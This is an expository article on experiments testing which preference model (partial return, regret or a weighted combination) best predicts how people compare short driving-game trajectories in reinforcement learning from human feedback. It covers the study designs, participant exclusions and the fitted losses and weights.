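# Experiments on how people compare trajectories: which preference model fits their choices

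## Comparing short stretches of behaviour, and the models of how people choose

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to specify beforehand what earns reward, which is hard for many tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgments instead. In the form that Christiano and colleagues made popular, a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. After many such choices, an algorithm looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns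 a number to every step, under which those choices would be likely. The agent then trains on this reward function.

To infer people's goals from their choices, an algorithm must assume how they get from goals to choices, because it cannot observe this. Knox compares the problem to interpreting head movements in a set of talk slides, *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*. Suppose someone answers an offer of an oil change by moving their head. Understanding the answer requires a rule that connects head movements with wishes, and the rule that works in most countries gives the wrong answer in Bulgaria. For clips of behaviour, that rule is the preference model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one stretch of behaviour to another, given a reward function. With the wrong formula, an algorithm can infer the wrong goals even if every participant answers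 honestly and carefully.

Researchers usually fix the formula and infer the reward function from people's choices. Two sets of experiments reverse this, reported in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught participants a reward function, as the scoring rules of a small driving game, and then asked them to compare trajectories. Since the researchers knew the rewards, they could test which formula best predicted the answers.

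### Reward, value and advantage

The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the standard description of such tasks. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, and an action is what the agent does in that state. Each action brings a reward, which may be negative, and leads to a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment until the episode ends. Knox lists utility, fitness and negative cost among other fields' names for much the same quantity. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state.

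Two further quantities measure expected future return. The state value V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it acts optimally from there on. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a, which may be a poor one, and acts optimally afterwards. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. Despite its name, the advantage measured against an optimal policy is never positive. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other, and its size is the expected return lost by taking that action.

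In the delivery task of Knox and colleagues, a van moves over a ten-by-ten grid, and the state is the van's position. A move onto ordinary road gives a reward of −1, a coin in a cell adds 1, and the move into the destination gives 50 and ends the episode. The full task has other surfaces and hazards, which the arithmetic below does not need. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones, so a state one move from the destination is worth 50 and a state two moves away is worth 49. A state d moves away is worth 51 − d, because the van makes d − 1 moves at −1 each before the last move gives 50.

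A segment is a short piece of such a drive, given as a sequence of states and actions without scores. The learning algorithm has to work out the rewards from where the van went and which segment the person picked.

### Adding up the reward

Most preference models have two parts. One part gives each segment a score, which we can write f. The other turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

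P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[f(first) − f(second)]))

This is the logistic choice rule. When the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and as the difference grows, the probability approaches 1 along an S-shaped curve. The rule comes from a 1952 model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which every item has a positive strength p and a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that replacing each strength with the exponential of an unbounded score gives the formula above. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

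The experiments leave the choice rule mostly alone. What they dispute is f. Christiano and colleagues used the sum of the rewards within the clip, now known as the partial return:

f = partial return = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(k)

Here k is the number of steps in the segment. Their clips lasted one or two seconds. They made one adjustment to the choice rule: they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is. In a footnote, they note that a plain sum implies the person doesn't care when things happen within the clip.

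Partial return has stayed the default. It takes little computation, since the algorithm only has to add up its current reward estimates, and much later research builds on it. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on self-driving vehicles, still uses it. Annotators choose the more ethically appropriate of two drives, and the model sums a learned reward over each drive and passes the difference through the logistic function. Agents trained this way perform well, but their performance is not direct evidence about how people choose, and Knox calls this part of the usual model "unstudied and unvalidated".

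Knox and colleagues make an intuitive case against partial return, the sum of rewards within a clip. They ask the reader to picture two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car starts in nearly as much danger but escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalised within the clip, so partial return gives the higher score to the car that is about to crash. Most people would presumably prefer the clip with the scrape. This is only an appeal to the reader's judgment, but it shows that partial return leaves out how good the situation was at the start and end of the clip.

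### Scores that look beyond the segment

Knox and colleagues proposed regret as the replacement. The word has a technical meaning here and does not refer to the emotion. When nothing in the task depends on chance, the regret of a segment is

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

The first term is the most reward the agent could have expected when the segment began. The bracket adds the reward it collected during the segment to the value of the state it reached, which gives the best total it can still achieve. Regret is the difference between the two. It is zero if every action in the segment was optimal and positive otherwise. Since less regret is better, the choice rule uses f = −regret as the segment's score.

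The general form, which also covers tasks with chance in them, adds up the loss at every step:

regret = sum over the steps of [V(s) − Q(s, a)] = −(sum of the optimal advantages)

The two forms agree when each move has only one possible result. Q(s, a) is then the reward for the step plus the value of the next state, so each step contributes V(s) − r − V(next s). When these contributions are added up over the segment, the values of the middle states cancel, and the only state values left are those of the first and last states.

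The regret model assumes more of people than the partial return model does, and Knox and colleagues state the assumptions. It still uses the logistic rule. It assumes that people can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour when they see it, which will be less true where they lack expertise, and that they give credit for a good decision even when bad luck spoils the result. Regret also takes more computation. State values depend on the reward function, so an algorithm that is learning the rewards has to compute or approximate the best possible behaviour again each time its estimate changes.

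A close relative reads the same quantities from the other side. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define the change in expected return as

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

The last two terms together are the change in state value, which measures progress toward the goal. The whole expression equals the negative of the deterministic regret, so the two models are the same when each move has only one possible result. When chance affects the results, the models differ because the change in expected return includes the effect of luck and the general form of regret does not.

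It is also possible that people look forward but not back. Someone comparing two clips may notice what the van earned and where it ended up, and pay no attention to where it started. An appendix to the 2022 paper covers this case under the name "expected return":

f = partial return + V(end)

The appendix has a minus sign in front of the whole expression. This must be a mistake, because the minus sign would make the formula favour the worse segment of every pair, and the accompanying text clearly describes a model in which more is better.

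All of the deterministic scores so far are special cases of a weighted model, which Knox and colleagues call logistic-linear:

f = w₁ × V(start) + w₂ × partial return + w₃ × V(end)

With weights (0, 1, 0), the score is just the partial return. With (−1, 1, 1), it is partial return plus V(end) minus V(start), which is the negative of the regret. With (0, 1, 1), it is partial return plus end value. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number changes only how decisive the predicted choices are. The weighted model is useful because fitting its weights to people's choices shows which simple model they are closest to. For the participants of Knox and colleagues, the fitted weights were closer to those for regret than to those for partial return.

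### When the person is wrong about the future

Every V so far is the true value under optimal behaviour. A participant does not have that number and has to go by an impression of how things will continue. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, build their model on the impression itself:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V̂(end)

Here V̂ is the person's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. If the estimate equals the optimal value, the model becomes partial return plus end value. If the person gives every end state the same value, only partial return affects the choice.

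In one example, a robot in a grid should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it moving one step left, to the edge of the grid, and the other shows it moving two steps toward the treasure. Each step has a reward of −1, so the partial returns are −1 and −2. Two people who both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly may still choose different clips. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end will choose the longer clip, while a person who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will choose the shorter one.

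This case is a problem for the regret model. Suppose the grid does not wrap around but the person believes it does, and the algorithm uses the true layout and assumes the person knows it too. The algorithm then treats the choice of the left-hand clip as evidence of a large reward at the left edge, and infers a goal the person does not have. The bootstrapped model can attribute the mistake to V̂ instead, because it estimates r and V̂ as separate functions. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the estimated r expresses the person's goals, under two axioms about how preferences over short stretches relate to preferences over whole futures. They also simulated two choosers on a five-by-five grid, one with correct beliefs and one who believed in wrap-around, and recovered the same reward function from both. Reducing the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took roughly 15,000 comparisons of short segments.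 No people took part, so the results show that the method can work if people choose in this way, but not whether they do.

Marklund and Van Roy cite one earlier finding as a sign that people take the future into account. In the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, the learned reward functions gave positive reward to behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. This is weak evidence about people, because the finding concerns runs whose 1,400 labels came from a program that compared summed rewards rather than from people. Christiano and colleagues report a better hint from the racing game Enduro, where human labellers tended to favour any progress toward passing other cars.

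### Three short drives

A small example in the delivery task shows how far apart the models can be. Each of three segments has three moves.

In segment A, the vehicle starts 6 moves from the destination and drives straight toward it, ending 3 moves away. In segment B, it starts at the same distance but drives away, ending 9 moves from the destination on a cell with a coin. Segment C takes place on a plain stretch of road elsewhere on the map, where the vehicle starts 12 moves from the destination and drives toward it, ending 9 moves away.

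| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to destination, start and end | 6, 3 | 6, 9 | 12, 9 |
| V(start) | 45 | 45 | 39 |
| V(end) | 48 | 42 | 42 |
| Partial return | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Change in state value | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Partial return plus end value | 45 | 40 | 39 |

Partial return ranks B first because of the coin, and ties A with C. Regret also ties A with C, but ranks both above B, which has a regret of 5. B's first two moves lose 2 points each: 1 as the penalty for moving, and 1 because the van ends up in a state worth 1 less. The third move loses only 1, because the coin offsets the penalty for moving. Partial return plus end value agrees with regret that A is better than B, but ranks B above C. C drove perfectly and B drove in the wrong direction, but they finish equally far from the destination and B has a coin.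 A person who chooses this way ignores where each drive began, and so has no reason to count the detour against B.

B's partial return is 1 higher than A's, so under the choice rule, the partial return model predicts that 73% of answers will favour B. A's regret is 5 lower than B's, so the regret model predicts that 99.3% will favour A.

The usual measure of such predictions is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each person's choice. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 80 of them choose A. Partial return has a loss of 1.31 on each of those 80 choices and 0.31 on each of the other 20, for an average of about 1.11. Regret has almost no loss on the 80 but 5.01 on each of the 20, because it gave B a probability of only about 0.007. Its average is 1.01, which is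 worse than always predicting 0.5, even though it ranked the pair as most people did.

The problem there is the units. A score difference of 5 means near-certainty only if one point of reward equals one unit on the logistic curve, and the task doesn't set that scale. If we multiply all rewards by 0.277, the best behaviour in the task stays the same, but the regret model now predicts 80% for A and its loss falls to 0.50. No positive multiplier can bring partial return's loss below 0.693 on this pair, because it ranks the two segments in the wrong order. Knox and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore fit a scale for each model before they compare losses. The later paper also reports noiseless accuracy, a cruder measure that doesn't use the curve. It is the share of choices that match a model which always picks the segment with the better score. In the invented crowd above,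 it would be 80% for regret and 20% for partial return.

### Pairs on which the models agree

Some pairs of segments cannot distinguish the regret model from the partial return model. When each move has only one possible result, the difference in regret between two segments equals the difference in their partial returns plus the difference in their changes in state value. If the changes in state value are equal, the two models give the same probability. For example, segments A and C both gain 3 in state value, and the regret and partial return models each predict an even split. Only the model that uses partial return plus end value predicts a different split.

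Knox and colleagues point out that the regret model reduces to the partial return model when moves are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and end the episode. The start values are then equal, and both end values are zero because nothing more can be earned after the episode ends. For example, two complete drives might start from a cell 6 moves from the destination, one direct and the other wasting 2 moves on plain road. Their partial returns are 45 and 43 and their regrets are 0 and 2, so the gap is 2 under either model. An experiment that showed people only complete drives from a common starting point could not test one model against the other, however many participants it had.

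Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that when two segments share only their start state, V(start) cancels, leaving a comparison of partial return plus end value. In the example, A and B start from equally good positions, so the gap between them is 5 under both models. Testing whether people allow for the starting point requires a segment like C, which starts somewhere worse. The later experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can't show whether people do this, because the two segments in a pair always start in the same state. When segments share an end state instead, V(end) cancels, along with any mistaken belief the person holds about that state. Marklund and Van Roy found in simulation that such pairs speed up learning under their model.

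Much of the feedback that people give on language models does little to show which preference model fits their choices. People usually compare two single replies to one prompt, so each segment has only one step, which according to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues effectively removes the differences between the preference models. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual procedure for fine-tuning language models follows from either regret or partial return, though with partial return one must also assume that later rewards count for nothing. Distinguishing the two requires tasks of several steps, with segments that stop partway through. To separate regret from the change in expected return, the task must also involve chance, so that a good decision can turn out badly.

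## How the experiments were set up

The researchers first teach participants the scoring rules of a game, so they know which rewards the participants are supposed to judge by. Nobody can observe a person's reward function. Without the teaching step, if a preference model predicted someone's choices badly, the choices alone wouldn't show whether the formula was wrong or the researchers had misjudged what the person wanted.

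Knowing the rewards also lets the researchers evaluate a learning algorithm. The algorithm infers a reward function from the segments and the choices, without seeing the rewards. The researchers then work out the best behaviour under that function and calculate how much reward that behaviour would earn under the rules that participants learned.

The experiments assume that people judge by the game's goal, at least during the session. Payment in the 2022 study didn't encourage this, since everyone received the same $5 and the dollars in the game were imaginary. Someone might understand that a coin earns $1 and still enjoy watching the van collect coins. Someone else might mind seeing it hit a sheep far more than the game's $50 penalty would justify. The analysis has to treat such tastes as failures of the preference model. Fitting a scale to each model doesn't correct for them, because it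 multiplies all the rewards by the same number, and the penalty for a sheep still equals the value of 50 coins.

### The delivery task

Besides ordinary road, coins and the destination, the full delivery task has brick, roadblocks, houses and sheep. Moving onto brick gives a reward of −2 instead of −1, and a roadblock in the cell subtracts another 1. Hitting a sheep gives a reward of −50 and ends the episode. If the van tries to drive into a house or off the edge of the map, it stays where it is and gets the reward for the surface under it, but any coin or roadblock there has no effect.

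Coins stay in place after the van collects them. The van could drive back and forth between two coin cells forever, but it would gain nothing, because a coin at best cancels the charge for the road. From every cell on the map, driving to the destination gives the highest possible total.

Knox and colleagues wanted a game in which people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells, since many real tasks are like this. In *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions*, an honours thesis on the same experiment, Hatgis-Kessell explains that the design deliberately violates the regret model's assumption that people can always estimate optimal behaviour. The difficulty should worsen the regret model's fit to people's choices more than the partial return model's. A person can follow partial return by only adding up the rewards of three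 moves, but to follow regret exactly they must know the best route both from where the van started and from where it stopped.

### A session in 2022

The instructions gave every amount in US dollars and described the goal as the best financial outcome for the van, so participants did not have to learn the words "reward" and "return". Between instructions, they drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules. They finished with two episodes on the map later used for the comparisons.

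Participants then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments in random order. The screen showed the two drives side by side, and participants could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers counted "same" as half a choice for each segment, so a model scores best on that answer by predicting an even split. They excluded "can't tell" answers.

The session ended with seven questions about the game. One asked for its goal, and the answer "to maximize profit" got full marks. Four asked what happens when the van runs into a house, a sheep or a roadblock, or enters the brick area. The last two asked whether running into a roadblock or entering the brick area is ever a good choice. The right answer to both is yes, in certain circumstances, because a costly cell can lie on the shortest way to the destination. These two questions test whether someone looks beyond the immediate cost, which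 is also the difference between regret and partial return. Including them could have biased the sample slightly toward regret, although someone who missed only these two would still have passed.

### From 143 people to 50

Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers had to be in the United States, have completed at least 100 earlier tasks, and have an approval rating of at least 99%. The researchers set the payment at $5, based on the median time in a pilot study and a target of $15 an hour, which implies about 20 minutes per session. They put the total cost of the experiments at $2,145, or $15 for each of the 143 participants, and do not explain why this is three times the stated payment. Because of an error, participants never saw the consent form. The researchers reported this to their ethics board, which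 allowed them to use the data.

The researchers removed 58 of the 143 people for scoring too low on the questions about the game, where the cutoff was 4.5 out of 7 points. They chose this cutoff after looking at a histogram of the scores, as a compromise between high standards and keeping enough data. They also removed 35 people who passed but preferred, at least once, a drive that hit a sheep to one that did not, which they took as a sign of poor understanding or inattention.

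That left 50 people, about a third of the participants, and 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs. Each person saw 40 to 50 pairs but gave an average of 36 preferences. The other answers were presumably "can't tell".

The sheep rule was so strict that one careless click was enough to exclude someone, and it removed 41% of the people who had passed the survey. It probably did little to favour either model over the other. A collision puts a loss of 50 inside the segment, so partial return and regret both rank that segment far below nearly any alternative, and neither model could predict the answers of people who chose it. Removing these people makes both models fit better, and the results describe people who understood the game and paid attention throughout. The researchers collected no demographic information, so it is unknown how the remaining people compare with the general population.

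### Choosing the pairs

Three moves in four directions make 64 possible segments from each cell. Knox and colleagues listed all such segments on the map and paired each with every other, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They then plotted each pair by how much its segments differed in partial return and in the change in state value. Partial return and regret favour different segments when one van collected more reward but the other made up for it with more progress toward the goal, as with segments A and B in the earlier example.

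The researchers deliberately took many pairs from the part of the chart where the models disagree. They also controlled how the drives began and ended. At each chosen point on the chart, they drew up to 20 pairs of each of these kinds:

- Neither drive ends the episode, and the two start in the same cell but stop in different ones.
- Neither drive ends the episode, and the two start and stop in different cells.
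- Both drives end the episode in the same cell, after starting in the same cell.
- Both drives end the episode in the same cell, after starting in different cells.

They discarded all other pairs. They then drew the participants' pairs at random from the remaining pool and continued collecting labels until each kind had roughly 20 labelled pairs at each point.

Selecting many pairs on which the models disagree makes it possible to separate the models with far fewer answers than a study with mostly pairs on which they agree would need. The models disagree more often on these pairs than they would on pairs drawn at random, so the gap between their average losses could well be smaller on random pairs. The pairs with different starting cells also make it possible to test whether people take the starting point into account.

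The researchers later added a second stage of data collection because the partial return model had learned poor reward functions from the first-stage pairs. In each of those pairs, both vans made the same number of moves before the segment or the episode ended. The second stage included pairs of drives with different lengths, and choices between these carry information about the penalty for each move. Some of the new pairs set a drive that ended the episode against one that did not. For others, the researchers took a drive that ended the episode, cut its first one or two moves, and paired the shortened version with the original. A participant might therefore compare three moves that finish at the destination with only the last of those moves.

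Knox and colleagues report 1,437 preferences for the first stage and 311 for the second. These add up to 1,748, which is 64 short of the total of 1,812. The mistake is probably in the 311, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report 375 second-stage pairs for a control group that went through the same procedure, and 1,437 plus 375 is 1,812.

### The later design

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether researchers can steer people toward a preference model. Each of their experiments compared a control group with groups they tried to steer. In the first experiment, the groups they tried to steer saw each segment's partial return or regret on the screen while comparing segments. This experiment kept the 2022 procedure, including recruitment on Mechanical Turk, the $5 payment and the two stages of pairs. The researchers lost the data on how many people they excluded from it.

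The researchers changed the design for the next two experiments. In the training experiment, they taught the steered groups to apply a particular preference model. In the question experiment, the groups differed only in the question that accompanied each pair. Participants came from Prolific, another online recruitment service, and had to be in the United States and fluent in English. The pay was again $15 an hour, which came to $7.50 for the training experiment and $3.75 for the question experiment, which took about half as long because participants did not have to learn a preference model.

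Each participant judged 50 pairs. In the training experiment, ten people per group covered 500 pairs. Every group within an experiment judged the same pairs, so the researchers can compare groups pair by pair, and differences between groups cannot be due to one group getting easier pairs. To keep the sets identical, they replaced each excluded participant with a new one who judged the same 50 pairs.

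Both drives in a pair started from the same cell. In 72 of the 500 pairs, one van made three moves and the other ended the episode sooner. The remaining drives were three moves chosen at random, without the extra sampling from the region where partial return and regret disagree. A loss from these groups is therefore averaged over a different mixture of pairs than a loss from the 2022 data, so comparing the two directly would be misleading.

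Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues based the figure of 500 answers on the first experiment. They split its data into smaller and smaller parts to find the smallest size at which the steered group's answers were always at least 100 times more likely than the control group's under the model the researchers were promoting. This is a reasonable way to plan a study of steering, but it doesn't show that 500 answers from ten people are enough to decide which model best describes a control group.

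The researchers again excluded people based on a survey and the sheep rule. This survey had six questions, and the researchers again used a histogram to choose the cutoff, 3.5 points. As an attention check, the last pair in every session included one drive that hit a sheep and one that did not. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment.

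| Experiment and group | Took part | Excluded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, control | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Training, toward partial return | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Training, toward regret | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Question, control | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Question, toward partial return | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Question, toward regret | 22 | 13 | 9 |

In the question experiment, the researchers could not find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the checks. By then they worried that the pool of available people might have changed, so they stopped at nine in every group.

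Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but uneven exclusions can undo this. The group trained toward regret and the control group each ended with ten people, but the regret group had lost only 1 of its 11 members, while the control group had lost nearly half, leaving the better performers. Extra teaching alone does not explain the difference, because 9 of the 19 people trained toward partial return failed even though they also had extra lessons. Perhaps learning to work out the best possible final score forces people to understand the whole game. With so few participants, chance may also have played a part.

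The two control groups followed the same procedure, so together they provide 19 people whom the researchers did not try to influence. After removing "can't tell" answers, the researchers had 473 preferences from the training experiment's control group and 434 from the question experiment's control group. Two follow-up experiments kept most of this procedure but changed the task. One used a space-themed grid with different rewards, and the other added tunnels that send the van to a random exit.

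### What participants saw while practising

The practice maps are a possible source of bias. In the first experiment of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, every participant, including those in the control group, practised with four numbers on display. These were the partial return, labelled "score", the best possible score from the start, the best possible score given the moves so far, and the difference between those two best scores, labelled "opportunity cost", which is the regret. The instructions explained opportunity cost as the least amount of money lost by taking this route instead of the best one. The control group no longer saw these numbers during the comparisons, but its members had already driven several maps with their own regret on the screen.

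If the 2022 participants practised in the same way, their preference for low-regret segments may partly reflect what they had learned to look at while playing the game. Neither Knox and colleagues nor Hatgis-Kessell mentions such a display in describing the 2022 sessions, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that the teaching in their first experiment followed the 2022 procedure.

The control group of that experiment even appears to be the 2022 sample. It had 42 people in the first stage and 8 in the second, 50 in total, and its 375 second-stage pairs are exactly the number implied by the 2022 total. Both papers also report the same mishap with the consent form. However, the later paper reports 1,418 first-stage pairs instead of 1,437, and it describes the two drives in those pairs as always starting in different cells, whereas the 2022 selection included pairs with a shared start. Even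 if the samples are different, the 2022 participants probably saw their opportunity cost while practising.

It is harder to judge how much this matters. The display also included the partial return, and nobody told participants to use any of the numbers in their comparisons. Practice was also meant to give people a sense of how desirable different kinds of driving are, which someone with long experience of the game would have anyway. On the other hand, three of the four numbers concerned the best total available, and a label such as "opportunity cost" can make people think about what they lose by taking a route. People who label robot videos or game clips do not normally see a running count of their regret first.

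The question's wording may have influenced people in the same direction. In their first experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which shows better behavior?", which sounds like a request to judge the driving. For the control groups of the training and question experiments, they changed it to "Which path do you prefer?"

These later control groups also practised with a different display, which showed only the "score so far" (the partial return) and an explanation of what it meant. The group trained toward regret saw this number too, along with the "biggest possible score increase" (the value of the state the van had reached) and the "biggest possible final score" (the sum of the two). That group never saw the value of the starting state, because it cancels when both drives begin in the same cell. Any bias from the control groups' practice display would be toward partial return, so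 if their choices still fit regret better, the display of opportunity cost cannot fully explain the 2022 result.

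## How well each model predicts people's choices

Knox and colleagues tested the preference models against their 1,812 choices in two ways. They checked whether people respond to progress toward the destination when the difference in reward stays the same, and they measured how much probability each model gave to the answers people chose.

### Progress at a fixed difference in reward

In many pairs, one segment collected more reward and the other made more progress, so a correlation between choices and progress would partly reflect the reward. To separate the two, Knox and colleagues compared each pair only with others that had the same difference in partial return. In one set, the first segment collected $1 less than the second, and in another, $2 less.

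Within each set, the partial return model predicts the same probability for every pair, whether the first van ended up near the destination or drove off in the wrong direction. If people chose by partial return alone, their choices within a set would be unrelated to the change in state value. But people tended to choose the first segment more often when it made more progress than the second. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how consistently one quantity rises with another. It was at least 0.3 in both sets, with p below 0.0001, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation this strong less than once in 10,000 tries.

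They used only these two differences because they required more than 30 choices per set and pairs on both sides of the point where the regret model changes its prediction, and no other differences met both conditions. For example, when the first segment collected $1 less than the second, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first only if its state value rose by over $1 more than the second's.

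This test does not require choosing a scale or assuming the logistic curve. Any formula that depends only on the difference in summed rewards predicts that choices within a set are unrelated to progress, so the result counts against all such formulas. A correlation of 0.3 does not necessarily mean that people cared little about progress. Because each answer was only "left", "right" or "same", even people who cared a great deal about it would show a correlation well below 1 if they sometimes answered inconsistently.

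Participants may not have worked out state values at all. On ordinary road, the state value rises by $1 with each move closer to the destination, so someone who only noticed whether the van was getting closer would produce the same correlation. Someone who disliked watching a van double back might produce a similar correlation. The test also combines the start and end of a segment in one number, so it can't show whether people pay attention to both.

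Knox and colleagues also plotted the whole data set, with differences in progress on the horizontal axis, differences in partial return on the vertical axis, and colour showing the proportion of people who chose each segment. If people chose by partial return, the colour would change only from bottom to top. If they chose by regret, it would change along a diagonal, because a dollar of progress would count as much as a dollar of reward. They judged by eye that the diagonal pattern fitted better.

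Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drew the same plots for their later groups and again judged by eye that progress had its own influence on choices in every control group. That influence was much weaker among people they had trained to choose by partial return, so the plots can show when people rely less on progress.

### The losses

The second test used ten-fold cross-validation. Knox and colleagues divided the choices into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them, and measured its cross-entropy loss on the tenth. They repeated this until each part had been held out once, then averaged the ten losses.

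The only parameter fitted for the partial return and regret models is the scale, a factor that multiplies all the rewards. Fitting it keeps a model from having a high loss merely because the game counts in dollars rather than some other unit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues justify this by noting that multiplying a reward function by a positive factor doesn't change how it ranks policies.

As the scale approaches zero, every model's predictions approach 50%. Fitting a formula unrelated to people's choices would bring its scale close to zero and its loss close to 0.693, the loss of a coin flip. A model's fit is therefore best judged by how far its loss falls below 0.693. Partial return and regret have one fitted number each, so neither is more flexible than the other. The weighted model has three, one for each of its weights.

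| Preference model | Fitted numbers | Loss | Typical probability of the actual choice | Share of the weighted model's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Partial return | 1 | 0.620 | 0.54 | 50% |
| Regret | 1 | 0.573 | 0.56 | 83% |
| Weighted model | 3 | 0.548 | 0.58 | 100% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's losses and do not appear in the paper itself. The typical probability is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to people's answers. The last column divides each model's improvement over a coin flip by the weighted model's improvement, which is 0.145. Partial return achieves about half of that improvement and regret about five sixths.

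Regret predicts choices better than partial return does, but all of these models leave most of the uncertainty about any single choice unresolved. Regret raises the typical probability from 0.50 to 0.56, and even the weighted model reaches only 0.58.

Some of that uncertainty would remain under any model. If people split 76 to 24 on every pair, a model that predicted this split exactly would still have a loss of 0.55, about the same as the weighted model's. The weighted model could therefore describe people's choices nearly perfectly, if people disagree with one another or answer inconsistently, or poorly, if they choose quite consistently. Distinguishing these possibilities would take many answers to the same pairs, and the 2022 data contain only about 1.5 per pair.

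"Same" answers also raise the lowest loss that a model can reach. Each counts as half a choice for each segment, so a model's loss on it is at least 0.693, even if the model predicts an even split. If a fifth of the answers were "same" and the weighted model predicted an even split on all of them, its loss on the other answers would be about 0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.60 for the chosen segment.

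Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done. They fitted this chance to the data, starting from 1%, 10% and 50%, and reported the best test loss of these runs. To their surprise, the three models' losses stayed at 0.620, 0.573 and 0.548. One likely reason is that a random answer raises a model's loss a lot only when the model gave the other answer a probability near 1. The most lopsided comparisons in the game are between hitting a sheep and avoiding it, and the researchers had already excluded everyone who got one of these wrong. For closer comparisons, a smaller scale can account for occasional careless answers just as well.

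### What the fitted weights show

Averaged over the ten fits, the weights were −0.18 for the start value, 0.34 for the partial return and 0.32 for the end value. With these weights and everything else equal, $1 more in collected reward raises the probability of choosing a segment from 50% to 58%, and $5 more raises it to 85%.

For easier comparison with the simpler models, Knox and colleagues rescaled the weights to make the largest equal to 1:

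| | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial return plus end value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The end value affects people's choices almost as much as the reward collected. This is the clearest evidence against the partial return model, which gives the end value no weight. People gave a van less credit for ending in a good position if it had started in one, as the regret model predicts, but the start value has only about half the weight that model predicts.

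The fitted score can also be written as

partial return + 0.53 × change in state value + 0.41 × V(end)

In this form, people give credit for progress and some extra credit for ending in a good position. For the three drives in the earlier example, regret and partial return both predict an even split between A and C, the two direct drives. But the fitted weights predict that 70% of people would choose A over C, because A ends nearer to the destination, although it made no more progress. They predict that 83% would choose A over B, the drive that detours to a coin.

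The weight on the start value is about halfway between −1, its value under regret, and 0, its value under partial return plus end value. The other two weights fit both models about equally well. Knox and colleagues report no loss for partial return plus end value, so the published losses don't show which model is the better simple description of people's choices. Its loss could be slightly above or below regret's 0.573. The evidence that people choose by regret is therefore weaker than the evidence that they consider more than the reward collected.

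The start value may have a low weight because people pay more attention to where a van has got to than to where it came from. People may also misjudge how good a position is, which would weaken the measured effect of any state value. Misjudgment alone doesn't convincingly explain the low weight, though, because the end value kept nearly its full weight, so people would have to be much worse at judging where a drive began than where it ended. The low weight could also be an average of some people who take full account of the start and others who ignore it.

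It is also unclear how precise the weights are, because the paper gives no margins of error for them. The ten fits can't provide any, since any two of them share eight of the nine parts they used. Only pairs whose segments start in positions of different value help estimate the weight of the start value, so that estimate is based on fewer than 1,812 choices.

Still, the departure from exact regret is probably more than noise. The weighted model has only two more fitted numbers than regret, and its loss is 0.025 lower, which adds up to about 45 over all the choices. By the same measure, regret fits better than partial return by about 85.

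### How much the gap depends on the sample

The choices came from 50 people, who gave about 36 answers each. Someone who looks for the shortest route will do so on pair after pair, so one person's 36 answers give less information about people in general than 36 answers from different people would. The total advantage of 85 is therefore weaker evidence for regret than it would be if all the choices were independent, in which case they would be about 10^37 times more probable under regret than under partial return.

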